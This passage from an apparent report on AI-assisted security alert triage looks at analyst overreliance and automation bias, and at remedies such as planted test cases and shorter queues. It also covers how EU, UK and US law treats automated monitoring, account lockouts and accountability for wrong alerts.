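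Reusing a draft does not show whether an analyst checked it, because a correct draft is worth copying. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) treats pasting a whole answer without careful review as typical of people who rely too much on AI. But it measured overreliance in 77 participants by planting misinformation in the model's answers and tracking how much of it reached their final work, a test nobody ran at the university.

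There is some evidence that analysts check the machine's output. At first, the Companion reported its search results only as text, and analysts barely used it. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Ordinary software took the screenshots, so the language model could not invent them. Use rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four, although the researchers also improved the layout of the reports over the same period. In another case, an analyst asked where a web domain had come from and discovered that the model had made it up.

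A screenshot can confirm a search that the Companion made, but it can't show whether the Companion missed one it should have made. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no further message after the opening request. By the end of the study, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The study therefore gives good evidence that analysts trusted the Companion and some evidence that they checked its work, but it cannot show how often their checks would catch a wrong dismissal.

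### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by locking an innocent employee's account because software flagged it as stolen, and the second by overlooking an intruder because no alert appeared.

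Few researchers have run quantitative experiments on security analysts, as *Cry Wolf* (2020) pointed out, and much of the evidence therefore comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

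Some of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped. Comparing against people who had no AI is more useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that did this and found that wrong advice made them less accurate than those without AI, as it did in Microsoft's trial.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many SOCs probably create a similar imbalance in effort by letting analysts close an alert with one click but requiring a written report to escalate it.

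Explanations from the machine do not reliably stop reviewers from accepting its mistakes. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This may be why the Companion's screenshots helped, since an analyst can check one at a glance. The false verdicts in Microsoft's trial also came with explanations, but an analyst could check those only by investigating the email.

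### Can oversight work?

Doubts about human supervision of machines are much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial plants in which computers ran the process and people watched for faults. She observed that engineers automate a task because the computer does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the computer does it properly. She called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, because the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

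She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A SOC that makes analysts type a reason for every closed alert could have the same problem.

Reviewers' skills can also erode over time. Bainbridge warned that operators who only monitor lose the ability to take over, and that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills from manual work that later generations will never do. Most analysts at the university SOC were students learning the job through routine triage. The SOC's managers gave the Companion only to the more experienced analysts, who were more likely to notice its mistakes. If an agent did all the routine triage, it is unclear how new analysts would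 gain the experience needed to review its work.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as courts, policing and welfare, and compared the policies' assumptions with the evidence. He found that people often follow an algorithm's wrong advice and, when they do overrule it, tend to choose the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

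Green also argues that an ineffective reviewer can do harm. Suppose a company considers an agent too unreliable to close alerts alone, so it requires an analyst to approve each closure. If the analyst cannot spot the agent's errors, the company has adopted a tool it does not trust, with only the appearance of a safeguard. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it, before they adopt it.

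Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is mixed and that human operators have caught errors made by automated systems. They also point to designs that use people more selectively. In one, software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose from all the answers.

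*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people mainly as a source of error, and argues that human variability is indispensable. At the university SOC, for example, 15 of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign came from one signature for a tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, and the Companion had no tool that could have provided this information. But an intruder could use the same kind of tunnel, and analysts might assume it was a student's.

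Microsoft's trial does not fully support either position. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught more than half of its false clearances, so their review was not merely for show, but they caught far fewer than analysts who had not seen it. This makes Green's demand for testing more persuasive than a general judgement for or against human oversight, because a company cannot tell from an organisation chart how well its reviewers will catch mistakes.

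### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and intend to do the job properly. In a SOC, meeting these conditions depends largely on whether analysts have time, evidence, authority and feedback.

Analysts in Microsoft's trial took about two minutes per email. At the Illinois research centre described earlier, the whole team would have had between two and 11 seconds per alert. A reviewer with only those few seconds can do little more than read the machine's classification and accept it.

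The evidence also has to be independent of the agent. An agent's search can return nothing even when relevant evidence exists, so the reviewer needs the original logs and enough time to run a different search.

A reviewer has authority when their refusal has an effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An analyst who can disagree with an automatic lockout but cannot reverse it is in much the same position. In practice, so is an analyst whose manager questions them every time they disagree with the software but never when they agree.

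Feedback is the hardest of these to provide, since an analyst who wrongly agrees with the machine to dismiss an attack may never find out. Bainbridge argued that operators develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Motivation matters too, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats it as a question of job design. A SOC that rewards analysts for the number of tickets they close gives them a reason to agree with the machine quickly.

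### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Planting test cases is the most promising remedy because it measures reviewers' performance and gives them feedback. Airports already do this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and learn whether they caught them.

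In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers added displays with feedback, and false alarms did not rise noticeably.

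However, when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they mainly got better at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A SOC that plants only phishing emails might therefore make its analysts better at spotting phishing but no better at spotting an intruder gaining administrator rights. Searching for letters is also very different from investigating an alert.

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that plants whole attacks in the network traffic of a security operations centre (SOC) and compares analysts' reports with what happened. A SOC could use the same method to test how well analysts review the alerts an agent dismisses. It would need about 40 planted cases under each review arrangement to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 17% from one of 46%. Six analysts receiving two cases each per week would reach that number in about a month.

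Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Telling analysts immediately afterwards that an error was planted might limit this problem, but neither Bainbridge nor Becker and colleagues tested that in a SOC.

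Random re-checks of dismissed alerts are easier to arrange but find little when attacks are rare. The earlier estimate was one find in ten years. Choosing which alerts to re-check would help. In the ALERT-BENCH study, about 18% of dismissals were wrong when the agent's searches had found no records, compared with 9% of other dismissals. A reviewer who re-checked the first group would find about twice as many mistakes as one who re-checked the same number of other dismissals.

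Analysts in Microsoft's trial missed far more attacks when they could see that the agent had cleared them, so whoever re-checks an alert should not see the agent's verdict. Even then, a second reader may not catch the missed attacks. Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether having two people search reduces the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

"Cognitive forcing" means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer, for example by asking analysts for their own judgement before they see the machine's verdict. *AI Watchdog* reports that such methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but it cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026)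 notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. Requiring an initial judgement on every alert would also use up much of the time the agent saves, so this method suits a sample of alerts, or decisions with serious consequences, better than a whole queue.

A related idea is to show evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects relevant information about an alert and shows what counts for and against each type of attack. With its help, 13 people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21% more accurately and took 24% less time. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and the result does not show what happens when the assistant selects misleading evidence.

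Limiting queue length addresses fatigue more directly. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that a trained and motivated analyst's ability to identify threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. At two minutes per alert, the decline can begin before the analyst has reviewed ten alerts. The review also describes attackers who flood a SOC with harmless signals to wear analysts down before the real attack.

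Rosso and colleagues provide some experimental support for shorter queues. In their experiment, 124 students, nearly all in pairs, spent 50 minutes looking for two planted attacks in a university network's alerts. Of the 31 groups whose configuration produced fewer irrelevant alerts, 17 reported the harder attack, compared with 9 of the 32 groups with the noisier configuration. There was no clear difference for the easier attack. Unlike analysts on an ordinary shift, the students knew that there would be at least one attack.

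That experiment removed irrelevant alerts, whereas a limit on queue length leaves the excess alerts for another analyst or unread. If a company has 500 alerts to review in a shift and caps each analyst at 50, it needs ten analysts, better detection rules or an explicit decision about which alerts will go unread.

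## What does the law require of automated monitoring and blocking?

European data protection law lets companies monitor their networks for attacks, and it restricts fully automatic decisions only when they seriously affect a person. Security law requires some companies to automate their monitoring where feasible. As of December 2026, neither clearly requires a person to look at an alert before software dismisses it.

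### Permission to monitor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most security logs, because an account name identifies an employee and an IP address often can. A company therefore needs a legal basis for collecting them. Recital 49 describes network and information security as a legitimate interest if the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights or duties. Article 6 is binding, and it requires the company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people it monitors.

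A company can easily justify checking whether an employee is signing in from a country they have used in the past 90 days. Recording every keystroke to learn how each employee types is harder to justify, because it collects far more personal data and a second login factor might serve the same purpose.

The GDPR also requires any new use of the logs to be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected them. A security team therefore can't simply give its download counts to managers who want to know who works hardest.

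EU regulators discussed false positives as early as 2017, in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, considered software that scans outgoing emails for leaked data and sometimes flags harmless ones. It said that employers should tell staff what rules the software follows, and that the software should warn the sender before a flagged email goes out so that the sender can cancel it.

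In the same year, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the case of an engineer whose employer had read his online messages and dismissed him. It found that the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

National law can add limits. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council (the elected staff representatives) to introduce a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour, even if the employer bought it for another purpose. Most UEBA software would count as such a system.

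### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. This right works as a ban, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that a company can breach it even if the person never objected.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may use software to make a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because employees can seldom refuse freely. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

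A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. The Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An analyst who approves lockouts every few seconds would probably not meet this standard.

The 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21) extended the ban to some scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

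The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

Security scores can have the same effect. A model rates an employee's behaviour, and somebody with no access to the model acts on the rating. The Court did not specify how much reliance is too much. The legal risk is fairly low if a manager reads the logs, asks the employee for an explanation and sometimes disagrees with the score, and higher if the manager has acted on every high score for two years.

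### Three cases

The phrase "similarly significantly affects" has no precise definition in the GDPR. The Working Party's guidelines ask whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it excludes or discriminates against anyone. Applied to security, the test gives these results:

| Case | Did software decide alone? | Is the effect serious enough? | Does Article 22 apply? |
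|---|---|---|---|
| Software isolates a laptop for an hour | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Software closes a freelancer's account | Yes, unless a person genuinely reviewed it | Yes, if it ends paid work | Yes |
| Managers dismiss a worker after receiving a behaviour score | Depends on how heavily they relied on the score | Yes | Yes, if they relied on it heavily |

In 2021, a district court in Amsterdam held that Article 22 of the GDPR did not cover the temporary blocks that the ride-hailing company Uber placed on drivers when its software detected possible fraud, because the blocks had no lasting effect. Losing a laptop for an hour is similar, because it is a nuisance for most employees and the effect ends when the software reconnects the machine.

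The answer could change if the hour mattered more, for example because the employee missed a paid shift. Repeated isolations are harder to judge. A night worker might lose access ten times in a year while colleagues on the day shift never do. Each isolation would be minor, but together they could damage the worker's record. Article 22 concerns "a decision", and the guidelines do not explain how to assess ten minor decisions together.

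Closing a freelancer's account is much more serious if they find work through it. The Working Party gave cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had permanently deactivated some drivers' accounts by automated decision, and that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

The company would find it hard to argue that automatic closure is necessary for its contract with the freelancer if it could have suspended the account and asked somebody to look at it in the morning. A short automatic suspension followed by a human decision on closure would protect the company nearly as well and would probably comply with the GDPR.

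Automatically suspending a worker's account might not comply with the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a worker's account, and the article makes no exception for security. Read literally, this would stop a delivery platform from automatically suspending a courier's account at 03:00 even if a thief were using it. The platform might still be able to demand a second login factor, which the real courier can supply.

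In the third case, Article 22 does not apply if the managers investigate properly and decide for themselves, although employment law still does. If they dismiss whoever the score identifies, *SCHUFA* suggests that the score itself counts as the decision. SCHUFA was a separate company, whereas a security team and the managers usually work for the same employer. This difference weakens the employer's position, because the employer is responsible for both the score and the dismissal.

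### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the check had used and how, in terms an ordinary person can follow. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable approach would be to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result.

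In the earlier example, downloading 286 or more files in a day triggers an alert. If the company dismissed an employee solely because of that alert, a good explanation might be that the employee's 400 downloads triggered it and that 285 would not have. The employee needs this information to contest the decision, but a thief could use it to avoid the next alert.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, and decides how much to disclose. A company that wants to keep its thresholds secret from attackers could ask for similar treatment, though the judgment dealt only with trade secrets and other people's data.

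Such an explanation may be difficult to produce for an anomaly score from a neural network. Google's Facade, for example, calculates its scores by comparing two lists of numbers. A company could translate the result into "nobody you work with had opened this file", but it would have to check that this was why the score was high.

### Will Article 22 change?

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban on exclusively automated decisions. The new wording would allow such decisions where one of the existing conditions is met, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

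The proposal's more practical change is that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The platform that closes the freelancer's account could then no longer fail the necessity test merely because someone might have reviewed the case in the morning.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted part of this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early Council draft because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's later draft from June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), seems to keep the article worded as a right but also to keep the looser test for contracts.

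None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Negotiations can begin only after that, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

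The Council's position would also let a service read data from a user's device without consent when technical security requires it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). This exemption would help websites that run scripts to tell people from bots. Because the rule is in a directive, member states would have 24 months to adopt it.

The Council also wants to require companies to report a data breach to the authorities only if it probably poses a high risk to people, and to give them 96 hours to do so instead of 72. At present, they must report any breach unless it is unlikely to pose a risk. Companies may first learn that they wrongly dismissed an alert when they discover a breach, so regulators would hear about fewer of these mistakes.

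Finally, Cornelißen reports that companies would find it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for personal data. How much easier is still unclear. The change could affect a dismissed worker who asks for the security logs to challenge the dismissal.

### Security tool or worker monitoring?

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and two of them lead to opposite conclusions about whether security software is covered.

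One category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large data centres. Recital 55 excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". The other category, in point 4 of the annex, covers AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, and has no exclusion for cybersecurity.

Recital 55 only explains what a safety component is, and is not a general exemption for security tools. Software that falls outside the infrastructure category can still fall within the employment category.

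Whether it does depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions and marketing. A tool that looks for stolen accounts evaluates whether the right person is using an account, and provides little information about how that person works. A tool that ranks employees by how likely they are to misuse their access evaluates their behaviour quite directly, and employees can lose their jobs because of a high rank. Many products, including Facade, do both, so the distinction may be hard to maintain in practice.

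Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment, but not those that profile people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data to analyse someone's behaviour, reliability or movements. Building a baseline of an individual employee's activity meets that definition.

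The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Law firms' summaries show how the draft treats security software:

- **Infrastructure.** The test is whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains. A tool used for cybersecurity is a different kind of component.
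- **Employment.** A tool may be high-risk if it materially influences decisions about workers, even when a human makes the final one, according to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.
- **Biometrics.** SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists identifying people by their keystrokes, without their active participation, as high-risk. Recital 54 of the Act, however, excludes biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity.
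- **Products.** AI used for cybersecurity could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026).

The employment test matters most for the behaviour score in the third case. Like the test in *SCHUFA*, it depends on how much a score influences a decision rather than who signs the dismissal letter. But "materially influences" seems easier to satisfy than "draws strongly", so a score could make a system high-risk without bringing the dismissal under Article 22.

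An employer can also turn an ordinary security tool into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. For example, an employer might buy software that detects stolen accounts, then start sending the software's scores to managers for performance reviews. Under Article 25, a company that makes a change like this takes on a provider's legal duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Few employers would be equipped to carry out these duties for software they did not write.

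### Oversight and notice under the AI Act

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may not protect them from it.

The employer has separate duties under Article 26. It must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would let a worker's lawyer or a regulator check what the software reported. The employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

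Article 86 also gives workers a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even if software did not make the decision alone. So if a manager considered a behaviour score along with other evidence, the worker could still ask what part the score played.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same classification, so it probably has little effect before then.

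Until that date, an employer that scores its workers' behaviour must follow data protection and employment law but not the AI Act's rules on oversight and notice. The GDPR already requires the employer to tell workers what data it collects and why. The employer will usually also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people. The Working Party gave systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing that needs one.

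### Security law asks for automation

Security law encourages companies to rely on software, even though data protection law limits what software may decide alone. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires organisations in important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets detailed requirements for digital businesses such as cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, social networks and companies that manage other firms' security.

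These businesses must automate their monitoring "to the extent feasible", run it continuously or at regular intervals, and do so in a way that "minimises false positives and false negatives". Where appropriate, they must set thresholds that trigger an alarm automatically, and they must make sure a qualified response follows in good time.

A company can't minimise both false alarms and missed attacks by adjusting a threshold alone. In the download example, a higher threshold cut the number of harmless alerts but also let the thief's 400 downloads pass. Better data or a better model can reduce both errors, and the regulation can sensibly require a company to look for such improvements. It gives no guidance on how many more false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more attack.

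The regulation also does not distinguish between errors that annoy an analyst and those that lock somebody out. A company could comply by measuring false positives across its whole system, even if the same few night workers kept triggering them.

The implementing regulation gives a company a good argument for collecting the logs, but a weak one for blocking accounts automatically under Article 22 of the GDPR. One of that article's exceptions covers decisions authorised by law, and recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service as a possible reason for such a law. But the implementing regulation requires only automated monitoring and alarms, not automated lockouts, and it contains no safeguards for the person locked out.

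The possible fines do not clearly favour blocking more or blocking less. Under the GDPR, a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion can be fined up to 4% of turnover, or €40 million, for breaching Article 22, and up to 2%, or €20 million, for inadequate security. NIS2 provides for security fines of a similar size for the most important organisations. In practice, though, regulators are much more likely to hear about a stolen database than about a wrongly closed account, so a cautious company may still prefer to block too much.

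### The UK and the United States

The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they inform the person and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These rules took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify somebody. The Act also lists network security in the main text of the law as an example of a legitimate interest, which is a firmer basis than recital 49.

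Under these rules, a British company could let software close the freelancer's account and offer a review afterwards. For the behaviour score, the question would be whether the managers had "meaningful human involvement" in the dismissal. The Act makes the extent of profiling relevant to that question, so a manager's signature alone would not settle it.

British employers need to justify the monitoring itself. The UK data protection regulator's guidance *Employment practices and data protection: monitoring workers* (2023) tells them to explain to staff what they monitor and why, to choose the least intrusive method that works, and to monitor covertly only in exceptional circumstances.

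Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with California's rules on it. They must give notice before using it, explain its decisions on request, and in many cases either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Significant decisions include suspending or dismissing workers and independent contractors, so the rules could protect the freelancer, but they would not normally cover losing the use of a laptop for an hour.

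The California rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a decision if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This test is more precise than the EU's, and an employer could meet it with a properly documented review.

California exempts firewalls, antivirus and anti-malware software provided that they do not replace human decision-making. Businesses may also withhold details from their explanations if revealing them would make it harder to detect security incidents. This rule deals with the problem of the employee and the thief more directly than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does, but it lets the business decide first what to withhold.

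Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, excluded cybersecurity tools, firewalls and anti-malware software from the high-risk category unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as one about someone's employment. Like California's exclusion, this one depends on what the software is used to decide, not on whether the vendor calls it a security product. The legislature later postponed the Act, so it is more useful as a model for drafting than as a guide to current duties. The EU's employment category would be clearer with a similar rule.

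### Decisions under no clear duty

The law deals most fully with automatic actions that seriously harm an identifiable person, but most decisions in the alert process are not of this kind.

The most important automated decision is the dismissal of an alert. Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person a decision is about, but an employee has nothing to complain about when software closes an alert about them. If the dismissal is wrong, the people at risk are those whose data an intruder might steal. The GDPR requires appropriate security, so a company might break the law by using an agent that misses half of all attacks, but a regulator would usually find out only after a breach. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires the businesses it covers to assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance. It does not require a person to make the assessment, or anyone to re-check a sample of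 the alerts that software has closed.

Changes to a model or its threshold are regulated even less. Unless the system is high-risk under the AI Act, no rule clearly requires a customer's security team to approve a vendor's update, or requires the vendor to announce that activity that used to raise an alert will no longer do so. After a decision never to raise an alert, the original logs may be the only record a regulator can examine.

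Short lockouts usually fall below the threshold of Article 22, no matter how often they happen to the same person. Blocking a visitor from an ordinary website because of a bot score usually does too. The company must still process the visitor's data fairly, but it does not have to offer a human review, and the visitor may never learn that a score was involved.

Data protection law also offers little protection when the target is not a person. Article 22 does not apply if software disables the account that runs a company's nightly backup, or if a cloud provider suspends a business customer. The suspended customer depends mainly on its contract.

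The duty to minimise false positives applies only to the digital businesses listed in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. A hospital or a factory may fall under NIS2, but neither is on that list. EU law requires their security measures to be appropriate and proportionate, but does not specify how often those measures may be wrong.

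## Who answers for a wrong alert, and what makes that possible?

Someone is accountable for a decision if they must explain and justify it to a person or body that can question them, judge the answer and impose consequences. This is roughly the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). Several organisations usually contribute to a wrong alert, and the person it harms can rarely question more than one of them.

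This definition of accountability requires both an explanation and the possibility of consequences. A vendor that publishes a frank post-mortem has explained itself, but it faces no consequences if its customers can't claim damages or easily switch to another product. Dismissing an analyst without asking what happened doesn't meet the definition either, because the company never heard the analyst's explanation.

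### One locked account

Suppose the employee who signed in at 03:00 and downloaded 400 files was at a conference abroad. Software locks the account two minutes later, and nobody at head office restores it until 09:00. Five parties had some part in this:

| Party | Part in the lockout | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Designed the model and chose its default threshold | Knows nothing about the conference |
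| Outside monitoring firm | Wrote the playbook that locks accounts | Cannot see the employer's travel bookings |
| Employer's security team | Bought the service and accepted its automatic actions | Cannot inspect the model |
| Analyst on shift at the monitoring firm | Saw the notice and left the lock in place | Can unlock the account but has no evidence that the sign-in was genuine |
| Employee | Opened work files on a work trip | Could explain everything but has lost email and chat |

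The vendor can point out that customers are free to change the threshold. The monitoring firm can say it never received a list of travellers, the security team can say it relied on the experts it had hired, and the analyst can say they followed the playbook. All of this may be true, yet nobody decided that a traveller should lose six hours of work. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

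Responsibility for a wrong alert is most easily lost when nobody made an active choice. If the automatic lock was on by default, the vendor sees it as the customer's setting and the customer sees it as part of the product. Responsibility is also lost when nobody can both explain the score and unlock the account, because the vendor's engineers have the knowledge and the analyst has the authority.

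The employee has a contract only with the employer, so a complaint must pass through the security team and the monitoring firm to reach the vendor. The complaint will probably stop at the help desk, because unlocking the account solves the employee's immediate problem and leaves nobody with much reason to ask why the software locked it.

### Blaming the analyst

If anyone asks who is responsible for a wrong alert, the analyst is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even though they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

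One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly in conditions that automation had left them little practice in handling. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

An analyst can be in a similar position. If 40 lockout notices arrive in an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the analyst has 80 minutes of work to do in 60. Some wrong lockouts will stay in place however careful the analyst is. Anyone who reads the records later, though, will see that a human was on the loop and did not intervene.

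Elish developed the idea from a few well-known accidents, so it describes a risk but doesn't show how common that risk is. Operators can also be at fault. If the analyst had received only five notices that night and had ignored a phone call from the employee, blaming the analyst would be fair. In the public incidents described earlier, companies mostly blamed faulty data, rules or updates, not individual staff. They may assign blame differently for small mistakes that never become public, but there is little evidence either way.

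### CISA's inventory

A public register of automated systems is one way to let outsiders ask questions about them. US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, contributes to the inventory of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

In December 2024, CISA listed seven active uses and classed none of them as affecting people's rights or safety. One highlights unusual activity in terabytes of daily logs of traffic to and from federal agencies, and analysts decide what to investigate. Its entry replaced two older ones, for SIEM alerting models and advanced network anomaly alerting.

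Hysen (2024), then chief AI officer at DHS, explains in *AI at DHS* that the department merged inventory entries that used similar technology and had the same governance and testing. Merging makes the inventory easier to read, but a wrong alert comes from a particular model, and the public can no longer tell the merged models apart. CISA's description gives the technique and stage of development, but no error rate, threshold or responsible official.

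Human review seems to have mattered in deciding which uses affect rights. Hysen gives the example of border surveillance towers, which detect people automatically. The department decided that the towers did not affect rights, partly because agents review every alert. Hysen would have reconsidered if alerts sent agents out automatically. The same reasoning would fit CISA's anomaly detection, but its analysts mainly review what the model highlights, so their review offers little protection if the model misses an intruder.

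The inventory also leaves out some software that acts with less supervision. CISA mentions a commercial cloud security product that applies rules to prevent data loss without anyone configuring them by hand. Such products can stop an employee from sending a file, but the inventory rules at the time did not require a separate entry for this one.

### What the auditors found

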